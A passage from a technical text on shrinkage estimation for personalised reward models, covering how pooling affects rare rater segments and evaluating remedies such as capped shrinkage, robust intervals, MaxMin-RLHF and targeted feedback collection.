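For a PRISM rater with six ratings, V is 92. The first condition holds if the rater's true offset is less than 18 points from the mean, and the second if it is more than 6 points away. If offsets are normally distributed, shrinkage is the best of the three methods for about 49% of such raters. Complete pooling is best for the 42% closest to the mean, and the rater's own average is best for the remaining 9%.

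The break-even distance √(2τ² + V) grows as data become scarcer, so shrinkage does worse than the segment's own estimate for a smaller share of segments with few ratings than of segments with many. With 144 ratings, about 15% of raters lie beyond this distance, but shrinkage adds little to their error. Even at 30 points from the mean, the typical error rises by only 0.2 points. With six ratings, it rises by 4.7 points at the same distance.

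*Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* shows the effect by simulating ten means, each measured with a sampling variance of 1. Nine of the true values lie between −0.81 and 1.89, and the tenth is 4. Over 1,000 repetitions, shrinking toward zero reduced the average squared error for each of the nine but raised it from 1.08 to 2.04 for the tenth. The total across all ten still fell from 10.12 to 8.13. This pattern matches the first condition, because the true values have a mean square of about 2.5, which puts the break-even distance at about 2.4, and only the tenth value is farther than that from zero.

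Outliers in real data are harder to judge. In the baseball example, Roberto Clemente hit .400 in his first 45 at-bats, and shrinkage reduced his estimate to .294. He hit .346 over the rest of the season. According to the same text, he was an extraordinarily good hitter and the method shouldn't have shrunk his average so drastically. But his raw average was .054 too high and his shrunk one was .052 too low, so he was both unusually good and lucky. Raw averages were closer than shrunk ones for only two of the 18 players, and neither had stood out early in the season.

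### Which raters PEBS helps

Raj found that, compared with the global correction (complete pooling), PEBS reduced the error in predicting a rater's scores for 1,002 of the 1,394 PRISM raters (71.9%) and increased it for the other 392. In a separate comparison with each rater's own unshrunk line, PEBS had the lower error for 77.3% of raters.

Raj cites the 28.1% when he discusses how shrinkage harms raters from underrepresented groups, but the baseline makes it a poor measure of that harm. By the second condition, individual corrections do worse than complete pooling for raters close to the mean, because for them a correction mostly adds noise. With 46 ratings, the two methods do equally well for a rater 3.2 points from the mean, and about 23% of raters are closer than that. A very harsh rater, far from the mean, gains from almost any individual correction, however much PEBS shrinks it.

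The raters whom PEBS pulls too far should instead be among the 22.7% for whom it did no better than their own line. Under the first condition, about 15% of raters with 46 ratings should lie beyond the break-even distance. Both of Raj's counts are also affected by slopes and by chance errors in the held-out ratings, so they needn't match these predictions closely. He plots the gains against the number of ratings rather than distance from the mean, so his results don't show whether the unusual raters are the ones whose estimates PEBS makes worse.

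### When the estimate changes sides

In segment 5 of the six-segment example, 8 of 20 comparisons favoured the direct answer. Shrinkage moved the segment's log-odds from −0.4 to +0.19, raising its estimated preference for direct answers from 40% to 55%. All six shrunk estimates are positive, so a builder who looked only at their signs would conclude that every segment prefers direct answers, even though most comparisons in segment 5 favoured the other answer.

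The data don't justify that conclusion. Segment 5's posterior standard deviation is 0.26, or 0.29 if we include the uncertainty in the shared mean. With the larger figure, the 95% interval for its preference runs from 41% to 68%, and there is a 25% probability that the segment prefers hedged answers. The evidence that it prefers hedged answers is also weak, because if the segment were evenly split, hedged answers would win at least 12 of 20 comparisons 25% of the time.

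The data suggest, with a probability of about 88%, that segment 5 likes direct answers less than the average segment does, but this depends on τ². With τ² at 0.24, the value chosen using SURE, the segment's shrunk estimate is almost exactly zero.

We can work out how much evidence it takes to change the sign back. The equation for combining a prior with k votes out of n was k − nσ(θ) = (θ − μ)/τ². Setting θ to zero shows that the estimate falls below zero only if the votes for hedged answers exceed those for direct answers by more than

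2μ/τ² = 2 × 0.51 / 0.108 = 9.4

A segment's estimate can therefore be negative only if hedged answers lead by at least ten votes, and in segment 5 they led by four. A segment with nine or fewer comparisons can't get a negative estimate, even if every vote goes to the hedged answer.

Now suppose a segment truly prefers hedged answers by 60% to 40%. In 20 comparisons, hedged answers would lead by ten or more votes only 13% of the time, so the shrunk estimate would have the wrong sign in the other 87% of cases. Hedged answers would win a majority of the segment's own votes 76% of the time.

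Whether the sign change is a mistake depends on how the builder uses the estimate. A system that must choose one style for segment 5 should still choose direct answers, because the odds favour them three to one under this prior. Someone describing what different groups want should give the interval and the original vote count, because the shrunk estimate alone does not show the disagreement.

### Intervals that are right only on average

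The posterior interval for an unusual segment may not be wide enough to contain its true value. A 95% interval extends 1.96 posterior standard deviations to each side of the shrunk estimate. If the shared prior is correct, such intervals contain the true value for 95% of segments, a property called marginal coverage. *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (2026) notes that marginal coverage need only hold on average and may therefore be poorly calibrated for the data at hand.

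For a segment with a fixed true value, the interval has the wrong centre, and the error grows with the distance from the mean. If that distance is d standard deviations (D = dτ), the interval covers the truth with probability

Φ(1.96/√ω + b) − Φ(−1.96/√ω + b), where b = d√(V/τ²)

and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table applies this to four sizes of segment from the six-segment example, treating μ and τ² as known.

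| Comparisons | At the mean | 1 standard deviation away | 2 away | 3 away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 96% | 95% | 92% | 87% |
| 50 | 99% | 96% | 81% | 50% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 97% | 72% | 22% |
| 10 | 100% | 99% | 66% | 6% |

For a segment the size of segment 5, the nominal 95% interval covers the true value 72% of the time when that value is two standard deviations from the mean, and 22% of the time when it is three. Three standard deviations below the mean corresponds to a 38% preference for direct answers, which counts as extreme here only because the estimated τ² is small.

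These low figures don't lower the average coverage much, because under a normal prior fewer than 5% of segments lie more than two standard deviations from the mean. Segments near the mean have coverage above 95%, which offsets the low figures. *Exact adaptive confidence intervals for small areas* (2018) reports the same pattern for geographical areas, with coverage equal to its nominal level at only two true values. For a segment with 20 comparisons, those values lie about 1.2 standard deviations above and below the mean.

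Hoff (2022), in *Coverage Properties of Empirical Bayes Intervals*, warns that the groups with poor coverage are likely to be those of highest concern, such as students with low test-taking ability or counties with high household radon levels. He also describes an insurer that charges one premium to everybody who made the same number of claims, and so needs to know only their average risk. A reward model builder who wants to know what one community prefers, however, doesn't benefit from accurate intervals for other communities.

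Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2020) show in *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* that intervals based on a normal prior may contain the true values substantially less often than claimed, even on average, when those values aren't normally distributed. The distribution could be non-normal if most segments agree closely and a few form a separate cluster.

### When the sparse segments differ as a group

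So far, we have assumed that the amount of data in a segment is unrelated to the segment's true value. Some sparse segments then lie above the mean and others below it, so shrinkage makes some estimates too low and others too high. But if recruiters reach the fewest people in the communities whose tastes differ most from the majority's, shrinkage pulls the estimates for all of those communities in the same direction, and averaging them doesn't remove the error.

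Chen's *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters* addresses this problem. Its main example is the Opportunity Atlas, a dataset on how children from different American neighbourhoods fare as adults. One measure is the probability that a Black child whose parents are at the 25th percentile of income reaches the top 20%. Neighbourhoods with many low-income Black households supply more data, so their estimates are more precise, but they also tend to offer less mobility. The noisier estimates therefore come, on average, from more mobile neighbourhoods, and shrinking every estimate toward one mean systematically underestimates mobility there.

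The error can reverse a ranking. A neighbourhood in East Richmond, California, had a raw estimate about five percentage points higher than one in Englewood, New Jersey. Neighbourhoods with standard errors like East Richmond's also averaged about five points more than those with standard errors like Englewood's. Conventional shrinkage still ranked Englewood higher because it pulled East Richmond's noisier estimate further toward a mean that was too low for it.

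In simulations based on 15 measures of mobility, conventional shrinkage achieved on average 70% of the possible reduction in squared error compared with no shrinkage. Yet when Chen used it to select the most mobile neighbourhoods, the selected neighbourhoods were frequently less mobile than those selected using the raw estimates. The harm to selection depends on how strong the relationship is. For the measure that researchers had used in a housing programme in Seattle, the harm was mild enough that shrinkage still led to better selections than the raw estimates.

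A similar calculation for preferences shows how shrinkage could work against a minority. Suppose 80 segments have 400 comparisons each, and their true log-odds of preferring direct answers average 0.6. Another 20 segments have 20 comparisons each and average −0.2. Within each group, the true values have a variance of 0.04. A builder who ignores the difference between the groups would use a τ² of 0.142 and a shared mean of 0.52.

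| | Average preference for direct answers in the sparse segments | Expected squared error in the sparse segments |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 45% | – |
| Segments' own estimates | 45% | 0.200 |
| Shrunk toward the shared mean | 55% | 0.225 |

The sparse segments mostly prefer hedged answers, but their shrunk estimates on average show a preference for direct ones. Shrinkage also increases the total error over all 100 segments by about 9%, because the gains for the well-supplied segments are too small to offset the losses for the sparse ones. The weight ω no longer minimises the expected error, because it was derived assuming that sparse and well-supplied segments draw their true values from the same distribution. Shrinking the sparse segments toward their own mean of −0.2 would cut their expected squared error to 0.033.

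Raj raises a related concern about PRISM. If raters with few ratings come disproportionately from underrepresented populations, PEBS shrinks the estimates for those populations the most. A builder can look for a relationship between precision and preference by plotting each segment's estimate before shrinkage against its standard error. If there is none, the average estimate should be about the same at every standard error.

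Chen points out that the precision of an estimate based on votes also depends on how strong the preference is. On the log-odds scale, the sampling variance V is about 11/n for a segment that prefers one response by 90% to 10%, compared with 4/n for an even split. If two segments have the same number of comparisons, the one with the stronger preference therefore gets more shrinkage, even if recruitment is perfectly balanced.

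### Why small segments still need shrinkage

Leaving out shrinkage also harms small groups, because estimates for sparse segments are then mostly noise. If a segment shares the average preference of 62.5% for direct answers and has five comparisons, hedged answers will win a majority of its votes 28% of the time. A builder who trusted those votes would give the segment's members answers they don't want. This would almost never happen to a segment with the same preference and many comparisons.

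If the true log-odds of 1,000 segments are normally distributed with the mean of 0.51 and variance of 0.108 from the six-segment example, about 60 segments truly prefer hedged answers. Estimating each segment from only its own 20 comparisons would put 179 on the hedged side, 37 of them correctly. It would miss the other 23 that prefer hedged answers, so 165 segments in total would have the wrong sign.

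Shrinkage reduces the number of wrong signs to about 60, but nearly all of these are in dissenting segments. It puts only about four segments on the hedged side. Complete pooling would also get about 60 signs wrong, because it would miss every dissenting segment. With so few comparisons, shrinkage improves the estimated strength of preferences more than their direction. Its expected squared error is 0.070, compared with 0.108 for complete pooling and 0.200 for the segments' own estimates.

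For an unusual segment, the most important comparison may be with complete pooling, which is what an ordinary reward model does. For the PRISM rater with six ratings and a true offset 30 points from the mean, the estimate has a typical error of 14.3 points after shrinkage, but 30 points under complete pooling. Complete pooling also can't detect differences between segments, however much data is collected. If each of the 1,000 segments had 200 comparisons instead of 20, the shrunk estimates would correctly identify about 35 of the 60 dissenting segments, while complete pooling would still identify none.

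## Protecting rare segments from too much shrinkage

After shrinkage, the estimate for segment 5 favoured direct answers, even though 12 of the segment's 20 comparisons favoured hedged ones. A builder who suspects that such a segment really is different can protect it in several ways, each with drawbacks.

| Remedy | Choose it when | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink toward similar segments | Known facts about the segments predict their preferences | Each extra target is itself a noisy estimate |
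| Heavy-tailed prior | There are many segments and a few differ sharply | Moderate differences may shrink more |
| Cap on movement | A large error for one segment would be serious | Slightly larger average error |
| Robust intervals | The builder reports uncertainty for many segments | Somewhat wider intervals |
| Objective that favours the worst-served group | One language model has to serve every group | Training may optimise noise |
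| More feedback | The builder can still reach the sparse segments | Recruitment |

### Shrinking toward similar segments

Let m be the value toward which a segment shrinks. With ω = 0.35, segment 5's estimate is

0.35 × (−0.4) + 0.65 × m = −0.14 + 0.65m

Shrinking toward the shared mean of 0.51 gives an estimate of 0.19, or a 55% preference for direct answers. Shrinking toward 0 gives −0.14, or 47%, and raises the probability that the segment prefers hedged answers from about 25% to 70%. The estimate changes sign at a target of m = 0.22, so the builder needs a good reason for choosing either target.

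A good reason for choosing 0 would be that similar segments average 0. Segment 5 might consist of legal questions, for example, and people might be evenly split on other legal questions. Armstrong and colleagues describe how to find such targets using covariates, which are known facts about each segment, such as its topic or language:

1. Fit a regression of the segments' own estimates on the covariates. It can give precise estimates more weight.
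2. Estimate τ² from the differences that the regression doesn't explain, after subtracting the sampling variance.
3. Shrink each segment toward its fitted value, with ω = τ²/(τ² + V).

*Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* illustrates the idea with kidney-function scores for 157 volunteers. The scores fall with age, and the regression line predicts −1.46 at age 55, but the only 55-year-old scored −0.01. If each score has a sampling variance of 1, the shrinkage formula gives that person's score a weight of 0.70 and returns an estimate of −0.45. Shrinking toward the average of all ages would ignore the decline with age.

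τ² now covers only the differences that the covariates don't explain, so ω falls as the covariates improve. If topic explained half of the original τ² of 0.108, segment 5's weight would drop from 0.35 to 0.21, and a target of 0 would give an estimate of −0.09. The stronger shrinkage does less harm because the target is closer to the truth.

The standard error can itself be a covariate, which helps when sparse segments differ as a group from those with ample feedback. In the earlier example of 100 segments, giving the sparse segments their own mean cut their expected squared error from 0.225 to 0.033.

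Nested groups work similarly, except that each group's mean also shrinks toward the overall mean. Suppose the other legal segments average 0, but there are so few that this average has a variance of 0.05. If the true topic means vary around 0.51 with the same variance, the legal average gets a weight of one half and the target becomes 0.26. With ω still at 0.35, segment 5's estimate is 0.03, almost an even split. The average of a few similar segments therefore affects the estimate less than it first appears to.

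Covariates help only if they predict preferences. Demographic traits explained almost none of the variation in how harshly PRISM's participants rate, so a demographic target would hardly change their offsets. The builder should also choose the covariates before looking at segment 5's votes. Picking a target of 0 because most of those votes went to hedged answers would count the same votes twice.

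A builder without useful covariates could shrink every segment toward 0, which represents an even split. This never changes which response a segment seems to prefer, but it can add a lot of error. If the true mean is 0.51, a target of 0 raises the expected squared error for a segment with 20 comparisons from 0.070 to 0.180, nearly as high as the 0.200 without shrinkage. Re-estimating τ² around zero lowers the error only to 0.130.

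### Leaving clear outliers alone

With a normal prior, an estimate moves by (1 − ω) times its distance from the mean, so outliers move furthest. A Student-t prior has heavier tails, which means that very unusual segments are less improbable. Far from the mean, an estimate moves by approximately

V × (ν + 1) / distance from the mean

where ν is the number of degrees of freedom, and a smaller ν gives heavier tails. The movement gets smaller as the distance grows. During training, a builder can get the same effect by replacing the ridge penalty λd² with

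((ν + 1)/2) × log(1 + d²/(νs²))

where s sets the width of the prior. This penalty rises steeply near zero and then flattens, so large deviations cost little more than moderate ones.

The more extreme horseshoe prior multiplies τ by a separate factor for each segment and gives these factors a half-Cauchy prior, which allows values near zero and very large ones. Estimates close to the mean move almost all the way to it, while clear outliers barely move. This suits a population in which most segments agree and a few differ a lot.

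Another approach keeps the normal prior but caps how far any estimate may move. Efron and Morris introduced this limited-translation rule in 1971 and extended it to empirical Bayes estimates in 1972. It follows the shrunk estimate until that estimate is a fixed number of standard errors from the segment's own, and then stops. Ghosh, Papageorgiou and Forrester (2009), in *Multivariate limited translation hierarchical Bayes estimators*, define the cap by how unusual the segment's own estimate looks. For a single quantity, and ignoring the uncertainty in the shared mean, the largest allowed movement is

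c × V / √(τ² + V)

They also derive what the cap costs if the prior is correct. For a single quantity, the share of shrinkage's gain that it gives up is

2 × [(1 + c²)(1 − Φ(c)) − cφ(c)]

where φ is the normal density and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The cost is 15% for c = 1, about 10% for c = 1.2 and 1% for c = 2. It doesn't depend on V or τ², so one c is equally expensive, in this sense, for sparse and well-supplied segments.

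The table compares these methods for a PRISM rater with six ratings. Its values are in points from the shared mean. The Student-t prior has four degrees of freedom and the same variance as the normal prior, 115.7.

| Rater's own average | Normal prior | Student-t prior | Normal prior, capped at c = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8.4 | 6.8 | 8.4 |
| 30 | 16.7 | 17.1 | 22.3 |
| 45 | 25.1 | 33.5 | 37.3 |

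The Student-t prior protects only the most extreme rater. It pulls the rater at 15 points toward the mean more than the normal prior does, because it puts more probability close to the mean as well as in the tails. It also shrinks segment 5 more, because that segment's own estimate is only 1.6 standard deviations from the mean. A Student-t prior with variance 0.108 gives segment 5 an estimate of 0.23, which is further toward direct answers than the 0.19 from the normal prior or the 0.03 from the cap.

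For a PRISM rater with six ratings whose true offset is 30 points from the mean, the cap reduces the typical error from 14.3 to 11.9 points. The rater's own average has a smaller typical error of 9.6 points. The cap limits the typical error to about 12.3 points however far the rater is from the mean, whereas the uncapped error grows indefinitely with distance. Averaged over all raters with six ratings, the cap increases the typical error only from 7.2 to 7.4 points.

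Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, applied the rule to the 18 baseball players. Full shrinkage could make one player's expected squared error as large as 4.60 times that of his raw average. A cap of 0.68 standard errors reduced this worst case to 1.52 while keeping 80% of the expected total gain. It also moved Roberto Clemente's estimate from .290 to .351, very close to the .346 he went on to hit. (The .290 differs slightly from the .294 given earlier because Efron and Morris transformed the averages first.)

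For Thurman Munson, though, the cap made the estimate worse. He hit .178 in his first 45 at-bats but .316 over the rest of the season, so his poor start was mostly bad luck. Full shrinkage predicted .244, while the capped rule predicted only .218. A cap limits shrinkage for both unusual and unlucky players, because early results don't show which is which. On these data, a looser cap that keeps 90% of the expected gain had a lower total error than full shrinkage, while the tighter cap had a higher one.

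A cap is the easiest of these changes to add to a correction like PEBS, since it needs one extra line of code and its trade-off is known in advance. Heavy-tailed priors need numerical integration and enough segments to estimate the shape of the tails. With six segments, the result would depend mostly on the builder's choice of ν.

### Intervals that don't rely on a normal prior

A builder can also keep the shrunk estimates and widen their intervals. Armstrong and colleagues calculate that the average coverage of nominal 95% intervals based on a normal prior can fall to 74% if that prior is wrong. The possible shortfall is larger when shrinkage is stronger.

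Their robust interval has the form

shrunk estimate ± χ × ω√V

where the multiplier χ has to allow for both noise and the bias from shrinkage. An interval based on a normal prior uses χ = 1.96 × √(1 + V/τ²). The robust version instead looks for the distribution of true values that would cause the most misses, among all those with the estimated variance and kurtosis, and sets χ high enough to keep the average miss rate at 5% even then. Kurtosis measures how much of the variation comes from a few extreme segments, and equals 3 for a normal distribution.

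If the true values are normally distributed, this protection lengthens the interval by at most 11.4% when ω is at least 0.1, and by up to 39% when ω is smaller. In Armstrong and colleagues' application to American neighbourhoods, the robust intervals were still, on average, 12% to 25% as long as those from unshrunk estimates, depending on the specification.

But the coverage guarantee still holds only on average over segments. For a segment with 20 comparisons whose true value is two standard deviations from the mean, the normal-prior interval has 72% coverage, and lengthening it by 11.4% raises coverage to 83%. If the true value is three standard deviations from the mean, the same lengthening raises coverage only from 22% to 35%.

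Someone who needs an accurate interval for one community should use that community's unshrunk estimate. For segment 5, the interval is wide, running from a 22% to a 62% preference for direct answers. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that no method guaranteeing 95% coverage for every segment can shorten such intervals by more than about 15% in expectation.

Robust intervals are most useful for a report on hundreds of segments, because the method has to estimate the variance and kurtosis of the true values, and kurtosis is very hard to estimate from only six segments. The basic version also assumes that neither quantity depends on how much data a segment has. Armstrong and colleagues suggest relaxing this assumption by estimating both quantities separately for segments with similar standard errors and covariates.

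### Giving the worst-served group more weight

The remedies so far change an estimate or its interval, but a builder can also change the training objective. The simplest way is to multiply the log loss on a sparse segment's comparisons by some factor. With a factor of 4, training treats segment 5's 20 comparisons as 80, which raises ω from 0.35 to 0.68 and moves the segment's estimate to −0.11. However, the 20 comparisons are as noisy as before. For segments of this size, the expected squared error rises from 0.070 to 0.104, so a builder who does this chooses to accept more noise in return for less pull toward the majority.

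MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes the later step in which developers train the language model on the rewards. It fits a separate reward r_u for each group u and then looks for the language model π that achieves

max over π of min over u [average r_u − β × KL(π ‖ starting model)]

At each stage, training raises the reward of whichever group has the lowest average. An ordinary objective would raise the average over everybody, on which a small group has little influence. The KL term limits how far the language model moves from where it started.

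MaxMin-RLHF's weak point is that it doesn't pool the separate rewards. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) repeated one of the MaxMin-RLHF experiments with simulated groups. The task was to write film reviews for the IMDb dataset, and the majority preferred positive reviews while the minority preferred concise ones. Under MaxMin-RLHF, the minority's average score fell as its share of the data fell, and it came close to the majority's only when that share was at least about 20%.

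The noise in a group's reward depends on how many comparisons the group supplied, not on its share of the total, so the 20% figure is not a general threshold. A group that supplied 1% of a million comparisons would have 10,000, which would be plenty for many purposes.

SharedRep-RLHF keeps the MaxMin objective but changes the reward model. All groups share a layer of K features, and each group has its own non-negative weights on them that sum to one, as in LoRe. Mukherjee and colleagues derive an error bound for each group that falls as the whole dataset grows, while the bound for separate reward models falls only as the group's own data grows. The bound for the shared model seems to understate the error for very small groups, because only a group's own comparisons can determine its weights.

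They tested both methods on IMDb and on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, again with simulated groups. On IMDb the majority now wanted concise reviews and the minority wanted mostly positive ones. On GSM8K the majority mainly wanted short answers, and the minority mainly wanted answers that use guiding questions. The table shows the minority's average score. Training on the true rewards reached 0.81 on IMDb and 0.41 on GSM8K.

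| Minority share | IMDb, MaxMin | IMDb, SharedRep | GSM8K, MaxMin | GSM8K, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

SharedRep-RLHF was better at every minority share on IMDb and at shares up to 10% on GSM8K, but worse at 15% and 20%. One would expect this if sharing reduces noise but adds some bias. Two other GSM8K results are harder to explain: MaxMin-RLHF did better with a 1% minority than with a 5% one, and SharedRep-RLHF did slightly worse as the minority grew. The reported uncertainties on GSM8K are at most 0.004, far too small to account for these results, so they probably leave out differences between training runs.

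It is also unclear why sharing helped. There were two groups, and the researchers used two features on IMDb and 16 on GSM8K. With at least as many features as groups, each group can have its own feature, so their rewards need not have anything in common, even with a shared layer. The benefit may instead come from training one network on both groups' data.

The main objection to any MaxMin objective is that it can optimise noise in a small group's reward estimate. Suppose ten groups are equally well served. Nine have average rewards measured with a standard error of 0.1, and the tenth has a standard error of 0.63, like segment 6's. The tenth group will have the lowest estimate about 41% of the time. Training will then concentrate on raising a reward that is mostly noise, and may produce responses that nobody in the group likes.

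Mukherjee and colleagues partly address this by subtracting an uncertainty penalty from the reward, which discourages responses unlike those in the data. But they use the pooled data to compute a single penalty for every group, so it doesn't reflect the greater uncertainty about sparse groups. They also prove that finding the worst-served group may take very large datasets when groups are similar. The number of comparisons in their bound grows as 1/Δ⁴, where Δ is the gap between the worst-served group and the next, so halving the gap multiplies that number by 16.

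Comparisons also determine each group's rewards only up to a constant, so "the lowest reward" is undefined until the builder fixes a common zero. Mukherjee and colleagues do this by assuming that rewards are linear in a fixed set of features. They show that, even then, the group with the lowest reward is the one whose preferences favour particular responses least strongly. Careless raters' preferences also look weak, so a group with careless raters could appear to be the worst served.

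A MaxMin objective makes sense when one language model has to serve every group and the builder cares most about the worst outcome. If the model can respond to each group differently, estimating each group's reward well is more useful. In either case, the builder should shrink the group reward estimates and check whether training still favours the same group after refitting the reward models on resampled comparisons.

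### Collecting feedback where it changes most

New comparisons are the only remedy that adds information about the segment. With V = 4/n, the number needed for a given weight is

n = (4/τ²) × ω/(1 − ω)

For τ² = 0.108, a segment needs about 37 comparisons to reach ω = 0.5, 148 to reach ω = 0.8 and 333 to reach ω = 0.9. These numbers are inversely proportional to τ², which is uncertain here. Different methods gave estimates of τ² from 0.05 to 0.24, and the number needed for ω = 0.5 is 80 at the lowest estimate and 17 at the highest.

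A segment like segment 5 may need more than 37 comparisons. If it truly prefers hedged answers by 60% to 40%, its shrunk estimate has about an even chance of showing this preference after 47 comparisons and a 90% chance after about 115.

The expected squared error of a shrunk estimate, ωV, simplifies to

4 / (n + 37)

so one more comparison reduces it by about 4/(n + 37)². That is some 86 times as much in segment 6, which has 10 comparisons, as in segment 1, which has 400. If a builder can afford 100 more comparisons and cares equally about all six segments, the best plan is to bring the three sparsest up to 60 each. This means 50 for segment 6, 40 for segment 5 and 10 for segment 4.

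| Use of 100 new comparisons | Reduction in total expected squared error |
|---|---|
| All to segment 1 | 0.7% |
| In proportion to existing data | 5% |
| Bring the three sparsest to 60 each | 30% |

If some segments represent more users than others, the builder can weight each segment's error by its number of users. The best allocation of comparisons then makes n + 37 proportional to the square root of the segment's number of users, so a segment with four times the users should have twice the n + 37.

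These counts assume independent comparisons. If one person's judgements have a correlation of 0.2, as in the earlier illustration, a segment needs about 178 comparisons to reach ω = 0.5 when each rater makes 20, compared with about 67 when each makes five. Since no rater can contribute more than the equivalent of five independent comparisons, the segment needs at least eight raters to reach ω = 0.5 and 30 to reach 0.8.

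Recruiting more raters also helps when training shared reward features, according to Barreto and colleagues' error bound. But when the segment is a single person, the extra comparisons have to come from that person, preferably in new conversations.

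## Testing the estimates and using them to select or train responses

The reward model can't learn from comparisons that the builder holds out for testing. With the τ² of the six-segment example, holding out half of a segment's 100 comparisons lowers its shrinkage weight from 0.73 to 0.57. Cross-validation reduces this loss, because the builder can test on each part of the data in turn and then train the final model on all of it. A sparse segment still provides few comparisons to test on, and no single metric detects every kind of error.

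### Pair accuracy, log loss and calibration

Suppose the members of a segment prefer a direct answer to a hedged one 60% of the time. The table shows how four predictions of that preference would score on a large test set. The calibration gap is the difference between the predicted and observed shares.

| Predicted preference for direct answers | Pair accuracy | Log loss | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
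| 48% | 40% | 0.702 | 12 points |
| 55% | 60% | 0.678 | 5 points |
| 60% | 60% | 0.673 | 0 points |
| 95% | 60% | 1.229 | 35 points |

Pair accuracy is the same for the last three predictions, so it can't detect overconfidence. Log loss depends on the size of the predicted preference, but it is far worse for 95% than for 48%, even though 48% picks the wrong response. A builder can't tell from a drop in log loss alone whether the ranking improved or the model became less confident in its mistakes.

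On held-out PRISM pairs, Raj found that PEBS lowered log loss by 5.7% on average without changing pair accuracy. The median change was close to zero, so a minority of pairs produced the gain. The gain must come from the slopes, perhaps because they made a few confident but wrong predictions less confident. Raj attributes it to raters with unusual offsets, but a rater's offset cancels within a pair.

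A well-calibrated model can still rank badly. Suppose people favour the direct answer 90% of the time on half of the test pairs and 30% of the time on the other half. A model that predicts 60% for every pair is perfectly calibrated on average but gets only 60% of the comparisons right, while a model that could distinguish the two kinds of pair would get 80% right.

Good calibration over a whole test set can also hide errors on a rare segment. If 95% of comparisons come from people who prefer A 70% of the time, and 5% come from a segment that prefers it 40% of the time, a prediction of 68.5% for everyone is perfectly calibrated overall but 28.5 points too high for the segment. The builder therefore has to compute all three metrics separately for each segment.

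### What 50 comparisons can show

If a reward model ranks 65% of a segment's 50 held-out comparisons correctly, the standard error is

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 50) = 0.067

or about 7 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 52% to 78%. The model could be nearly useless for this segment or better than most published reward models. If ten raters made five comparisons each, and the model's successes had a correlation of 0.2 within each rater, the standard error would be about 9 points.

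Log loss is no more precise. A model that correctly gives the preferred response a 65% chance on every pair has an expected log loss of 0.647, compared with 0.693 for a coin toss. With 50 comparisons, the standard error of that difference is 0.042, almost as large as the difference.

Calibration is even harder to measure, because the usual method divides the comparisons into bins, leaving few in each. With 50 comparisons spread evenly over five bins between 50% and 100%, a perfectly calibrated model would show an average gap of about 10 points between predicted and observed rates by chance. For a sparse segment, it is better to pick one meaningful contrast, such as direct against hedged answers, and compare the average predicted probability that the direct answer is preferred with the share of comparisons in which it was.

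Comparing two reward models on the same pairs is more precise than measuring either one alone, because only the pairs on which they disagree affect the difference in accuracy. If they disagree on 10% of the 50 pairs, the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 points, but the comparison then depends on only five judgements.

A builder who tests many segments will also find some alarming results by chance. If the true accuracy is 65% in each of 20 segments, and each has 50 test comparisons, the lowest result will be around 52% and the highest around 78%. The builder can shrink these results too. If true accuracies have a standard deviation of 4 points between segments, a segment's own result gets a weight of 0.26, and a measured 52% becomes about 62%. As with rewards, shrinkage improves the results on average but can hide a segment where the model's accuracy is truly low.

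Testing many sparse segments together is a better way to decide whether to use shrinkage at all. With 50 comparisons from each of 200 segments, the standard error of the average accuracy is about half a percentage point. The average can show whether shrinkage improves accuracy for sparse segments as a group, but not which segments improve.

### Testing a reward model's uncertainty

A reward model can return an interval as well as a score, and a builder can test whether the intervals are accurate. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of producing the intervals. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. Each test comparison is then classified by whether the prediction was confident and whether it was right. A good model has many predictions that are confident and right, and few that are confident and wrong.

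*RewardUQ* also checks whether the bounds are calibrated. The upper bound on the probability that someone prefers A to B comes from the top of A's interval and the bottom of B's. If people choose A at a higher rate than this bound, the bound is too low. The test set includes each comparison in both orders because the order is arbitrary.

One of the four methods is closely related to shrinkage. It fits a linear reward with a ridge penalty to the embeddings z that a language model computes, and its uncertainty about a response is

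u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), where H = λI + Σ Δz Δzᵀ

Here Δz is the difference between the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses, and the sum runs over the training comparisons. The uncertainty is large for responses with features that rarely varied in those comparisons. If a segment had its own deviation, only comparisons from that segment would reduce the uncertainty about it. The formula omits the factor p(1 − p), which saves computation but counts each comparison as at least four times as informative as it is, so the builder has to widen the intervals to compensate.

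The other methods measure disagreement between several versions of the reward model. Two train an ensemble of small output networks or adapters, and one switches off random parts of a single model. The rewards from ensemble members can differ by constants that don't affect preferences but make the model look uncertain. A penalty that keeps rewards centred on zero prevents this.

The linear model had the highest combined score for accuracy and confidence in most settings, but an ensemble scored higher on one of the three training datasets. The size of the language model and the choice of starting model mattered most, and methods using fixed embeddings did much better when they started from a model already tuned to predict rewards. The experiments used general-purpose preference data and no policy training, so they don't show whether the intervals are right for rare segments or whether using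 them improves a language model's responses.

### A benchmark for personal preferences

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a test from 2,830 questions in the LaMP-QA dataset. Each question comes with a list of what that user wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one response that followed the list and one that avoided it. Human evaluators scored how well the responses met the user's wishes, giving those that followed the list about 4.9 out of 5 and those that avoided it about 1.5.

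Gemini-3-Flash itself was the best of 22 reward models, with accuracies of 72.4% for arts, 75.9% for lifestyle and 75.5% for society. The lifestyle accuracy is based on 989 questions, so its standard error is about 1.4 points, and sampling noise is a much smaller problem than in a segment with 50 comparisons.

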